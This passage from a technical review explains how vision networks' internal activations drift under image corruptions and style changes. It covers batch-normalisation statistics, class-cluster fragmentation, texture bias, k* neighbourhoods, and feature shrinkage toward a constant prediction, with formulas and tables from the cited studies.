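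Each block in a ResNet adds its output to a copy of its input, which bypasses the block on a shortcut. The number of channels increases at the start of each of the four stages, and the maps also shrink at the start of three of them. The copy then has a different shape from the block's output, so a convolution on the shortcut converts it. These convolutions are called downsampling layers, and each has its own batch normalisation.

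A natural explanation for the two peaks is that early layers respond to simple changes in brightness or contrast, while late layers respond to changes in more complex features, such as textures and parts of objects. The part about early layers follows fairly directly from how the first filters work, since each computes a weighted sum of pixel values. A filter that detects edges has weights that sum to zero, so halving the contrast of every image halves its responses and their standard deviation. Added brightness doesn't affect such a filter, but it shifts the mean response of a filter whose weights don't sum to zero. Independent noise with standard deviation τ adds τ² Σw² to the variance of the responses, where w are the filter's weights. If the clean standard deviation is 0.5, Σw² is 1 and τ is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 0.71. Each of these corruptions therefore makes some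 of the first layer's stored statistics wrong.

The late peak is more interesting because Schneider and colleagues measured the later stages after updating the earlier ones for the corruption. Once an early layer divides by the smaller standard deviation of low-contrast images, the edge filter's responses regain their usual scale, and later layers receive roughly normal inputs. A shift that remains in the late layers must therefore come largely from damage that rescaling cannot repair, such as noise replacing the texture of fur.

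This is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it. The layer-by-layer results average over all corruptions, so they cannot show whether contrast dominates the early peak and a corruption such as glass blur dominates the late one. The ranking of layers also changes when the distances are not normalised. Schneider and colleagues propose a more general hypothesis, that high-level differences between clean and corrupted images appear largely as changed means and variances inside the network.

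The two peaks cannot carry over directly to a ViT-B/16, which has no downsampling layers and uses 768 numbers per patch in every layer. Early layers are also hard to compare, because averaging the patch vectors hides noise that shows up in the batch-normalisation statistics.

### What happens to the class clusters

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, examined whether images of the same class stay together, which average drift does not measure, in a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They took 200 test images, 20 from each class, and recorded their activations at every layer. They then linked any two images whose activations were closer than a cut-off and counted each group of connected images as one cluster. At a cut-off of zero, there are 200 clusters of one image each. As the cut-off rises, clusters merge until only one is left.

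Their distance is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations, so it ignores the length of the vectors. Two scores describe how well clusters match classes:

- Global purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster.
- Per-class purity is the share of a class's images that lie in a single cluster, the one that holds most of them, averaged over classes.

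Athreya and Rosen tested corruptions only at layer 11, the last of 12 layers numbered from 0, so their results show the final damage but not the layer where it began. Clean images of the same class group together only near the end of the network. Per-class purity is at most 0.07 up to layer 6, then reaches 0.23 at layer 9, 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The table gives averages over three samples of images.

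| Corruption | Severity | Clusters | Per-class purity | Global purity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7 |
| | 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2 |
| | 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 34 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 93.8 |
| | 3 | 76 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 85.7 |
| | 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8 |
| Fog | 1 | 30 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 95.2 |
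| | 3 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 92.2 |
| | 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8 |
| JPEG compression | 1 | 57 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 89.2 |
| | 3 | 77 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 85.2 |
| | 5 | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80.0 |

Small differences in cluster count mean little. Athreya and Rosen counted between 18 and 52 clusters at layer 11 across ten samples of clean images, using the lowest cut-off they display, so mild fog and mild motion blur are indistinguishable from no corruption by this measure.

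The strongest Gaussian noise has a much larger effect. The number of clusters rises from 33 to 128, and per-class purity falls from 0.87 to 0.37. On average, a class's largest cluster now holds about 7 of its 20 images, down from about 17. Across the ten classes, these largest clusters hold roughly 74 images. The other 126 are spread over nearly as many clusters, so most of them must be alone in a cluster.

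Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes break into smaller clusters rather than mix, because global purity stays at 0.92 or above in every condition. If whole classes merged into shared clusters, purity would drop, since many images would be in clusters made up mostly of another class.

High global purity is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A cluster of one image is always pure, and Athreya and Rosen prove that global purity is 1 when every image is alone. With 128 clusters and 200 images, global purity cannot fall below 0.64, because each cluster contains at least one image of its majority class. Global purity also falls only a little when just two classes merge. If all the cats and dogs shared one cluster and the other classes stayed intact, it would still be 0.90.

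The way HOLE chooses cut-offs also favours splitting classes into fragments. HOLE uses a score that weights global purity at 0.7 and per-class purity at 0.3, so 200 images in separate clusters score 0.715, while a single cluster of all ten classes scores 0.37. When noise brings the classes close together, this score tends to favour a low cut-off that splits the classes over a higher one that keeps them whole but mixes them.

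The classes merge at higher cut-offs. In a separate test, Athreya and Rosen added their own Gaussian noise to clean images and found that classes merged at lower cut-offs than without noise, with cats overlapping dogs and cars overlapping trucks. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 10% of the pixels black or white, most classes had already merged at a low cut-off.

Both results make sense if noise increases the distances within each class relative to the gaps between classes. A low cut-off then leaves the classes in pieces, and a higher one joins pieces of different classes before each class is complete. With clean images, some cut-offs keep the ten classes mostly whole and mostly separate, but there may be no such cut-off under strong noise.

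Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the network misclassifies about 63 of the 200 images, but only about 10 lie in a cluster dominated by another class. Most of the misclassified images are therefore probably isolated points on the wrong side of a boundary between classes, unlike the blurred retriever that lands among the Labradors.

### Class separation in weights and activations

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) report that classes also become harder to tell apart when images come from another collection or are drawn in another style. They did not use ImageNet-C or its CIFAR versions, so their results concern other kinds of shift.

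Like MAGDiff, their method uses the products of activations and weights in fully connected layers, N_ij = w_ij a_j for input unit j and output unit i. A connection counts as significant for an image if

|N_ij| > n · Σ_k N_ik,

where n is the number of input units. For each class, they compute the share of images in which each connection is significant. They then compare two classes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for shares p and q at one connection is

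p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a connection is significant for 80% of retrievers and 20% of parachutes, it contributes 0.83. If the shares are 60% and 40%, it contributes only 0.08.

The average divergence between classes was much lower for ImageNet-R than for ordinary ImageNet photographs. It fell from 0.365 to 0.064 in InceptionV3 (another convolutional network), from 0.227 to 0.078 in ResNet-50 and from 0.121 to 0.034 in ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches. Khaitan and Banerjee link the change in InceptionV3 partly to outdated batch-normalisation statistics. These cannot be the only cause, because the transformer stores no such statistics and its divergence still fell by 72%.

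However, ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so some of the drop may be due to which classes it includes. In an untrained ResNet-50, the value falls from 0.0086 to 0.0031. This 64% drop is close to the trained network's 66%, although the absolute change is far smaller.

The evidence is cleaner in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, where divergence in the last layer fell from 0.282 on the original test images to 0.193 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes. In the untrained version of this network, it was 0.012 on both. Divergence also fell in the trained network's second-last layer, from 0.123 to 0.087, so the effect is not confined to the layer that computes the logits.

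Applied as printed, the definition of a significant connection gives a negative threshold whenever the contributions to an output unit add up to a negative number, so every connection to that unit counts as significant. When the sum is positive, hardly any connection can reach the threshold. In the last layer, the measure may therefore mostly reflect which logits are negative before the offsets are added. This would explain why exactly half of the connections in an untrained ViT-B/32 were significant for every image.

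Khaitan and Banerjee also tried measures that leave out the weights, and none of them behaved consistently. For example, the average distance between activations of different classes was 21.1 in an untrained ResNet-50 and 13.7 in a trained one, although training should separate the classes. In InceptionV3, the distance was 29.6 after training on randomly shuffled labels and 15.7 after training on correct ones. They conclude that the weight-activation measure is the more meaningful diagnostic.

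Part of the inconsistency probably comes from scale. The ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them rises with training from 1.02 to 1.03 in ResNet-50 and from 1.10 to 1.34 in ViT-B/32, though it falls slightly in InceptionV3. These figures compare trained networks with untrained ones rather than clean images with shifted ones, so they don't show whether activations alone lose class separation on ImageNet-R. Athreya and Rosen did find such a loss under corruption, using only activations and a distance that ignores scale.

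### Differences between noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions

In Athreya and Rosen's results, the four corruptions differ most at low severity. Gaussian noise and JPEG compression already bring the number of clusters close to 60 at severity 1. Motion blur has little effect at severity 1 but a large one at severity 3, and fog has little effect until somewhere above severity 3. Athreya and Rosen call fog the mildest of the four, but at severity 5 accuracy is lower under fog than under motion blur or JPEG compression.

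Conditions with similar accuracy also show similar fragmentation. Motion blur and JPEG compression at severity 3 leave accuracy at 85–86% and produce 76 and 77 clusters. Gaussian noise at severity 3 and fog at severity 5 leave it at 75–76% and produce 83 and 94 clusters. So quite different kinds of pixel damage can have much the same effect on the classes by the last layer.

One corruption from each group is weak evidence about the whole group. Sabour and colleagues publish accuracies for all 15 corruptions at severity 5, but not drift figures for each one. Drift tends to be larger where errors are more common, even among corruptions of equal severity, so accuracy roughly indicates which groups cause the most drift. The table shows their accuracies for the unadapted ViT-B/16, averaged by group.

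| Group | Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Blur | 67.1 | 45.1 |
| Weather | 75.8 | 67.0 |
| Digital | 53.4 | 53.3 |

Noise is the most harmful group of corruptions on CIFAR-100-C, but blur is the most harmful on ImageNet-C, even though the architecture is the same. This is possibly because CIFAR images have only 32 by 32 pixels. Even clean ones are smooth when enlarged to the size such a transformer normally takes, so blurring changes them less.

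Accuracy also varies widely within groups. In the weather group on CIFAR-100-C, it is 86.0% for brightness and 57.1% for fog. In the digital group on ImageNet-C, it is 67.6% for JPEG compression and 32.6% for reduced contrast. The group names describe where a corruption comes from, which is a poor guide to how much it disturbs the network.

Sabour and colleagues point out that a new draw of the same type of noise can move an image's activations in a different direction. When they make a corrupted training image worse, they therefore strengthen the original noise pattern wherever possible instead of drawing a new one. Defocus blur and JPEG compression involve no random draw, so they always move the same image's activations in the same way.

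In ResNet-50 as well, two corruptions from the same group, such as two kinds of noise, can shift the batch-normalisation statistics by the same amount and still produce clearly different accuracies. Schneider and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of this shift, measured by Wasserstein distance, to the error rate for one corruption in each group, then used it to predict accuracy on the group's other corruptions. The predictions were typically off by 5 to 15 percentage points, usually in a consistent direction.

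Athreya and Rosen made the most direct comparison of the two architectures by adding five kinds of noise to clean CIFAR-10 images. These included Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas.

| Noise | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 89.5 |
| Uniform | 93.0 | 76.0 |
| Speckle | 94.5 | 59.0 |
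| Gaussian | 91.5 | 63.0 |
| Poisson | 89.5 | 10.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 62.0 | 10.0 |

Salt-and-pepper noise does the most damage to the transformer. In ResNet-50, it ties with Poisson noise as the worst, and both reduce accuracy to chance. The class clusters at the end of each network show a similar pattern. Gaussian noise loosens the clusters but leaves some structure visible. Salt-and-pepper noise makes them overlap heavily in the transformer and destroys them almost completely in ResNet-50.

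The other kinds of noise rank differently in severity for the two networks. Poisson noise lowers the transformer's accuracy by only 6.5 percentage points but ResNet-50's by nearly 80, and speckle noise is the mildest for the transformer but not for ResNet-50. The transformer was fine-tuned on 5,000 images and ResNet-50 on 15,000, so the gap between them may not be due to architecture alone.

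## What does a change of style do to the activations?

A pencil sketch of a golden retriever keeps the dog's outline but loses its colour and most of the texture of its fur. A change like this alters how strongly each channel in a network responds on average and which channels respond together. When researchers repainted photographs in random styles, the images had hardly any close neighbours of their own class in the outputs of a ResNet-50. Real sketches and paintings are harder to study because there is no matching photograph of the same subject in the same pose to compare them with.

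### Style as channel statistics

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the style of a picture by the correlations between channels in a trained network. Take a layer whose channels are maps with N positions, and write F_i(p) for the response of channel i at position p. The Gram matrix of the layer has the entries

G_ij = (1/N) Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p).

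Suppose one channel responds to short diagonal strokes and another to orange. In a painting made of short orange strokes, both respond at the same places, so their entry is large. In a photograph of an orange ball beside a wire fence, both respond, but rarely at the same places, so the entry is close to zero. The sum runs over all positions, and shuffling them would not change it, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. To repaint a photograph, Gatys and colleagues adjust the pixels of a new image until its activations in a deep layer match the photograph's and its Gram matrices in several layers match the painting's.

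Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) is a faster method. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, describe it as matching the mean and standard deviation of features. If x is a channel's map for the photograph and y its map for the painting, the new map is

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

with each mean μ and standard deviation σ taken over the positions of one image. A second network, the decoder, then turns the new maps into a picture.

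For example, a map with the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the painting's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 1, the map becomes 9, 9, 11 and 11. The high values stay in the same places, and the correlation between the old and new maps is exactly 1. Yet the map has moved by 12.2 units, more than its original length of 8.9.

The two descriptions of style are closely related, since

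G_ij = μ_i μ_j + ρ_ij σ_i σ_j,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between two channels across positions. AdaIN replaces every μ and σ with the painting's but leaves ρ as it was in the photograph. It therefore reproduces the diagonal of the painting's Gram matrix exactly and the other entries only in part.

Sketches, like fog, can make the stored batch-normalisation statistics wrong. Recomputing the statistics on renditions is one way to test whether the wrong values cause errors.

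Whether a channel's mean counts as style or content depends on the layer. ResNet-50's penultimate features are the channel means of its last feature maps, so applying AdaIN to those maps would replace the retriever's features with the painting's, and the classifier would give the same output as it does for the painting. In an early layer, AdaIN changes the contrast and the amount of each simple pattern, but later layers can still detect the retriever's outline.

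### The texture-bias experiments

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. If a network identifies retrievers by their fur, a sketch without fur lacks most of the information it uses. That would explain why a change of style does so much damage.

Their main test uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Geirhos and colleagues first considered purer stimuli such as sketches, but these differed too much from the training photographs for standard convolutional networks. They turned to style transfer because it keeps more of the statistics of natural images. The final set has 1,280 images, made from 160 shape sources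 and 48 texture sources in 16 broad classes. If a network chooses the shape class n_s times and the texture class n_t times, its shape bias is

n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People mostly choose the shape, but networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Geirhos and colleagues also made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every training photograph takes on the texture of a random painting and keeps its label. Texture no longer predicts the class, and networks trained on these images rely more on shape.

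Later work found several faults in the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture often carries colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on stylised images did.

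The shape-bias score leaves out images that a network assigns to neither the shape class nor the texture class, and these can be the majority. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their classes, the networks named the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture class for 21%, on average. The top class was neither on roughly three quarters of the images, so the activations had probably left both clusters. The usual scoring considers only a few candidate classes, which raises the two figures to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted set. Papers also summarise the score differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, uses the median over classes.

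Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, or removed the colour. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Shape, 3 × 3 shuffle | Shape, 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
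| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear, and that better training reduces this dependence. But their treatments differ in strength. By their own measures, smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. The shuffle also adds artificial edges between the pieces. Smoothing reduces the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth but people's by only 2%, so this network seems to depend on texture more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on texture.

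Newer models no longer show a clear preference for texture on the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues tested three transformers from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and three from DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. All three DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model preferred shape. The other two OpenCLIP models had no statistically significant preference.

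Kim and colleagues also built their own test, REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture separately and scores the rank of the correct class among all classes. These six models all preferred shape on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. However, Kim and colleagues chose ten classes for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive textures, and judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected. The 0.49 may therefore not hold for ordinary photographs.

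*The Shape of Events* (2026) still uses cue-conflict images, and reports that a new training method moved a network's choices on them towards shape. It describes this only as a change of preference, because a network that prefers shape when the cues conflict may still rely on texture in other images.

### Turning the features back into pictures

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, looked for the texture bias in the penultimate features. They trained a generator to produce images that fit a given feature vector, then examined the images it produced from the features of stylised photographs.

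Many different images can produce the same features, because a classifier discards details such as the exact pose of the dog. Rombach and colleagues therefore needed a second variable for whatever the features leave out. They first trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code c and reconstructs the image from it. An invertible network t then takes the code and the classifier's features h and computes

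v = t(c | h).

Training minimises

½‖v‖² − log |det ∂v/∂c|

(plus a constant), averaged over images. The first term pulls v towards zero, and the second stops the network from squeezing all codes into one point. Together they push v towards a standard normal distribution that is the same for every h, so v should contain only what h lacks. To visualise some features, one draws v at random, runs t backwards to get a code, and decodes it. Anything that stays the same over many draws comes from the features, and the classifier discarded whatever varies.

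Rombach and colleagues generated pictures from the features of two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and one on Stylized-ImageNet. With ordinary photographs, both networks' features gave pictures of the right kind of object. With stylised photographs, the standard network's features gave unrecognisable pictures, while the Stylized-ImageNet network's features still gave the right object. With patches of pure texture, the standard network's features gave complete, natural-looking objects of the class that the texture came from. With sketches, the Stylized-ImageNet network's features could even give realistic pictures.

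This is consistent with stylisation removing what the standard network uses to identify the class. But the evidence is only example pictures, with no measurements, and t was trained on features from unaltered images. If stylisation moves the features to a region where t had no examples, t may produce meaningless images even if the features still encode the class. The second network was trained on stylised images, so its features for them lie in a region covered by training.

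### Class neighbourhoods after stylisation

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) report measurements for the same two kinds of network in *k\* Distribution*. For each image, they rank all other images by their distance from it and define k* as the position of the first one from another class. If a retriever's three nearest neighbours are retrievers and the fourth is a Labrador, its k* is 4. They then divide k* by the number of images in the class, so with 50 retrievers the value becomes 0.08.

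They then look at how the values are distributed within each class. If most are low and a few are high (a skewness above 0.5), they call the class "fractured", meaning it lies in separate pieces with other classes in between. If most are high (a skewness below −0.5), they call it "clustered". A class with a skewness between these values is "overlapped". The main results use the logits of a ResNet-50 and the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class. The table's last column converts the published averages back into ranks, which are approximate because of rounding.

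| Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) | Fractured classes (of 1,000) | Average k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 76.2 | 935 | 6 |
| Photographs | Stylised | 20.2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Stylised | Photographs | 60.2 | 994 | 3 |
| Stylised | Stylised | 54.1 | 999 | 2 |

Stylisation lowers the average k* from about 6 to about 1, so the nearest neighbour of most stylised images belongs to another class. It also fractures all 1,000 classes, but that count is a poor measure of the effect of style because 935 of them were already fractured in clean photographs.

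We would also expect an average k* of 1 if the images were arranged at random, because there are so many other classes. Yet the network classifies 20% of the stylised images correctly, about 200 times as many as by guessing, so the activations must retain some class information that k* does not detect. One likely reason is that distances between logit vectors depend on all 1,000 scores, while the prediction depends only on which score is highest.

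Noise has much the same effect. With strong Gaussian noise, the same network has an accuracy of 24.5%, an average k* of about 1.5 and 1,000 fractured classes. Fracturing therefore seems to accompany any large loss of accuracy, as it did with the corruptions Athreya and Rosen tested.

The random choice of painting may also add to the scatter. The activations of two retrievers in different styles could be further apart than those of a retriever and a parachute in the same style. If every image had the same style, as in a set of pencil sketches, the activations of a class might shift together more. Measuring k* among stylised images alone cannot detect such a shared shift, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves all distances unchanged.

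### Drawings in CLIP-type models

CLIP models offer a way to describe the direction of a style shift in words. Their image and text encoders produce vectors in a common space, where a picture should lie close to its caption. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) compares the shift from photographs to another style with a difference between two text vectors,

Δt = E_T(target description) − E_T(source description),

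where E_T is the text encoder and the descriptions might be "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a dog". The image shifts for sketches, sculptures, clipart and paintings agreed with suitable descriptions. For clipart, the matching words included "cartoon", "draw" and "illustration".

This suggests that part of a style shift has a consistent direction. If every image moved by exactly the same vector d, a linear output layer would give

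W(h + d) + b = (Wh + b) + Wd,

so every image would receive the same additions to its logits. A retriever with a logit of 12 and a nearest rival at 9 would change class only if the shift raised the rival by more than 3 relative to the retriever. But the text differences in this study are specific to each class, so they do not establish that all classes move by the same amount or in the same direction.

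For models trained on pictures and captions from the web, drawings may not count as a shift, since the training data can contain many of them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled for this by training new CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs plus chosen styles from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. Adding clipart and paintings made the models much better at sketches they had not seen in training, while adding infographics and quick doodles helped little or did slight harm. Performance on sketches therefore depends heavily on which other drawings a model has learned from. These results measure only accuracy, so they do not show where the sketches lie among the activations.

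Most evidence on how drift varies by layer comes from corrupted images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes linear classifiers trained on the activations of each layer of a ViT-B. The last layer worked well for flowers and CIFAR-10, where the fine-tuned network reaches about 99% accuracy. Intermediate layers became more useful for images with changed contrast (97.2%) and speckle noise (89.6%). If this carried over to style, the middle layers would keep class information about a sketch that the last layer loses. However, a newly trained classifier can detect this information even if the original output layer doesn't use it.

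Khaitan and Banerjee found weaker class separation on ImageNet-R than on photographs, but in ResNet-50 they measured only the final fully connected layer. Their result therefore does not show whether the separation was already weaker in earlier layers.

### Sketches have no clean original

Researchers can only compare a sketch from the web with photographs of other dogs, which differ from it in more than style. To see how much this matters, suppose that the features of retriever photographs have mean m_P and covariance Σ_P, and those of retriever sketches have mean m_S and covariance Σ_S. The average squared distance between a random sketch and a random photograph is

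‖m_S − m_P‖² + tr Σ_S + tr Σ_P.

If both traces are 50 and style has no effect, the root-mean-square distance between sketches and unrelated photographs is 10. If style moves every sketch by 5 units in the same direction, the distance rises only to 11.2. If each sketch had a clean original, the paired displacement would be 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. Finding that the distance between sketches and unrelated photographs is larger than the paired displacement of foggy photographs therefore does not reliably show that style moves activations further than fog does.

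Comparing the class means removes the two traces, apart from sampling error. The remaining difference includes more than style. For example, if most sketches show the whole dog from the side on white paper, while photographs often show its face against a lawn, the means would differ even if the network ignored drawing style.

Without matched classes, the comparison is less reliable still. Write p_S(c) and p_P(c) for the shares of class c among sketches and photographs. The difference between the overall means is then

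Σ_c p_S(c) (m_S,c − m_P,c) + Σ_c (p_S(c) − p_P(c)) m_P,c.

The second sum comes entirely from the mix of classes. Suppose a feature is 0 for every retriever and 10 for every parachute, whatever the style. A photograph set with equal numbers of both has a mean of 5, while a sketch set with 80% retrievers has a mean of 2. The feature appears to drift by 3, although style has no effect on it. Comparing ImageNet-R with the full ImageNet validation set has the same problem.

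In ImageNet-Sketch, a flipped or rotated copy is also likely to be its original's nearest neighbour, which could raise k* and make a class look more compact than it is. Neighbourhoods in this set can't be safely compared with those in the ImageNet photographs unless the copies are removed first.

Stylised photographs do have clean originals, so researchers can measure their paired displacement, but the results may not hold for real paintings. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on photographs alone, on photographs plus stylised copies, and on photographs plus real paintings. The table shows their results for PACS, a dataset with seven object classes. Here the stylised copies imitate particular artists, and the "new photographs" come from a different source than the training photographs.

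| Training images | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) | Accuracy on new photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Photographs and stylised copies | 87.3 | 77.4 |
| Photographs and paintings | 79.7 | 85.4 |

Training on paintings made the networks better at handling both corrupted images and new photographs. Training on stylised copies helped more against corruption but made the networks worse on new photographs. The same pattern appeared with a data set of materials such as wood and glass. The networks evidently learn different things from the two kinds of picture.

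Part of the difference is invisible to people. Lin and colleagues removed the finest detail from the stylised copies of the materials photographs, which hardly changed how they looked. Accuracy on noisy images then fell from 61.9% to 45.8%, close to the 43.7% of the network trained on photographs alone. Accuracy on paintings fell less, from 49.8% to 45.0%. The style-transfer network had apparently added fine patterns that affect classifiers but do not come from painting. A paired displacement measured on such images would include the effect of these patterns, so it is also unsafe to use as an estimate for real paintings.

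Style also lacks a severity scale like the one for corruptions, so researchers must decide how to measure strength before they can ask whether fog or watercolour causes more drift at equal strength. They could match the two by accuracy, as in the comparison of stylisation with strong noise, but this only shows how the activations differ when both changes reduce accuracy equally.

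## Do drifting activations shrink, grow or turn?

When an activation drifts, its length, its direction or both can change. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that noise, rotation and changes of style often weaken the signals in the later layers of a network. They attribute this to the activations turning away from the directions that the next layer amplifies. Studies of new-class inputs report units that respond unusually strongly. Most of these results can be true at the same time, although they seem opposed, because the studies measured different quantities in different layers.

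### Length, direction and confidence

With penultimate features h, the logit of class k is

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k,

where w_k is the row of output weights for that class and θ_k is the angle between w_k and h. Training tends to lengthen the features. As Yu, Shin and colleagues explain in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps pushing the probability of the correct class towards 1, and longer features bring it closer.

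Suppose a photograph gives "golden retriever" a logit of 12, "Labrador" 9 and the other 998 classes 0, with all offsets b_k at zero. The confidence is about 95%. If fog halves the length of the features without turning them, the two logits become 6 and 4.5 and the confidence falls to 27%, because the other 998 classes now hold about two thirds of the probability. "Golden retriever" still comes first. Further shrinking would move every class towards 0.1%, but with equal offsets it would not change which class comes first. A turn towards the Labrador weights can change the predicted class even if the length stays the same.

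### From a turn to a constant guess

A layer of the network computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the incoming activation, W the weights, b the offsets and σ a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, ranks incoming directions by how much W stretches them. Kang and colleagues observed that the activations of training images lie largely along the top-ranked directions, and those of shifted images less so.

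Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1. It maps a clean activation of (10, 0) to (20, 0). A drifted activation of (6, 8) has the same length as the clean one, but W maps it to (12, 0.8), whose length is about 12. A turn in one layer has therefore made the activation about 40% shorter in the next. If three successive layers each shortened it by 40%, about 22% of its length would remain.

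The offsets do not depend on the image, so they don't shrink. Once Wφ is small compared with b, the output is close to what the network would produce without any signal from the image. Kang and colleagues found that this output resembles the optimal constant solution, the best answer a network could give if it had to give the same one for every image:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(f, y_i).

Here ℓ is the training loss and y_i are the labels of the N training images. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, f* corresponds to the share of each class among the training labels. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the best constant guess is 10% for every class.

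In the extreme case, an activation has no component left in the directions that W amplifies. *Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure in which images from a new domain lie in the null space of the features that a classifier learned from its original domain, and demonstrates it in multiple networks. The effect of movement in the null space depends on whether it replaces the useful component or only adds to it. If W multiplies the second axis by zero, a move from (10, 0) to (0, 10) erases the signal, but a move from (10, 0) to (10, 10) makes the activation 41% longer and leaves the next layer's output, and therefore the confidence, unchanged.

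### Tests with rotation, noise and renditions

Kang and colleagues tested the mechanism on a four-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They rotated the digits by increasing angles and added increasing noise to the CIFAR-10 images. At several layers, they computed

E‖Wφ(x̃)‖² / E‖Wφ(x)‖²,

the average squared signal for shifted images x̃ divided by that for clean images x. A ratio of 0.25 means that the signal has about half its clean strength. In the later layers the ratio fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further the more layers the signal had passed through.

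To test whether a turn causes this, they computed the share of each activation's squared length that lies along the top singular directions of the next weight matrix. This share falls from 1 to 0.36 in the two-axis example above, and it also fell in the real networks as the shift grew. They then set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that the remaining layers computed an output from the offsets alone. That output was close to the best constant guess.

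A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Kang and colleagues reduced ImageNet to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, which avoids counting missing classes as drift. But they cannot separate style from content in this comparison. A sketch on white paper leaves much of the image blank, and Müller and Hein found that plain black images often produce short feature vectors. Some of the weaker signal may therefore come from the empty background.

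The effect can occur without outdated batch-normalisation statistics. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in versions of the MNIST network and AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

Kang and colleagues also examined the outputs of networks trained on eight datasets, with test sets including CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. To score the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test images from the training images. A score of 0.5 means it could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant guess, measured by KL divergence. Kang and colleagues point out that the score can mislead, because a test set containing only one easily recognised kind of training image would get a high score without being difficult.

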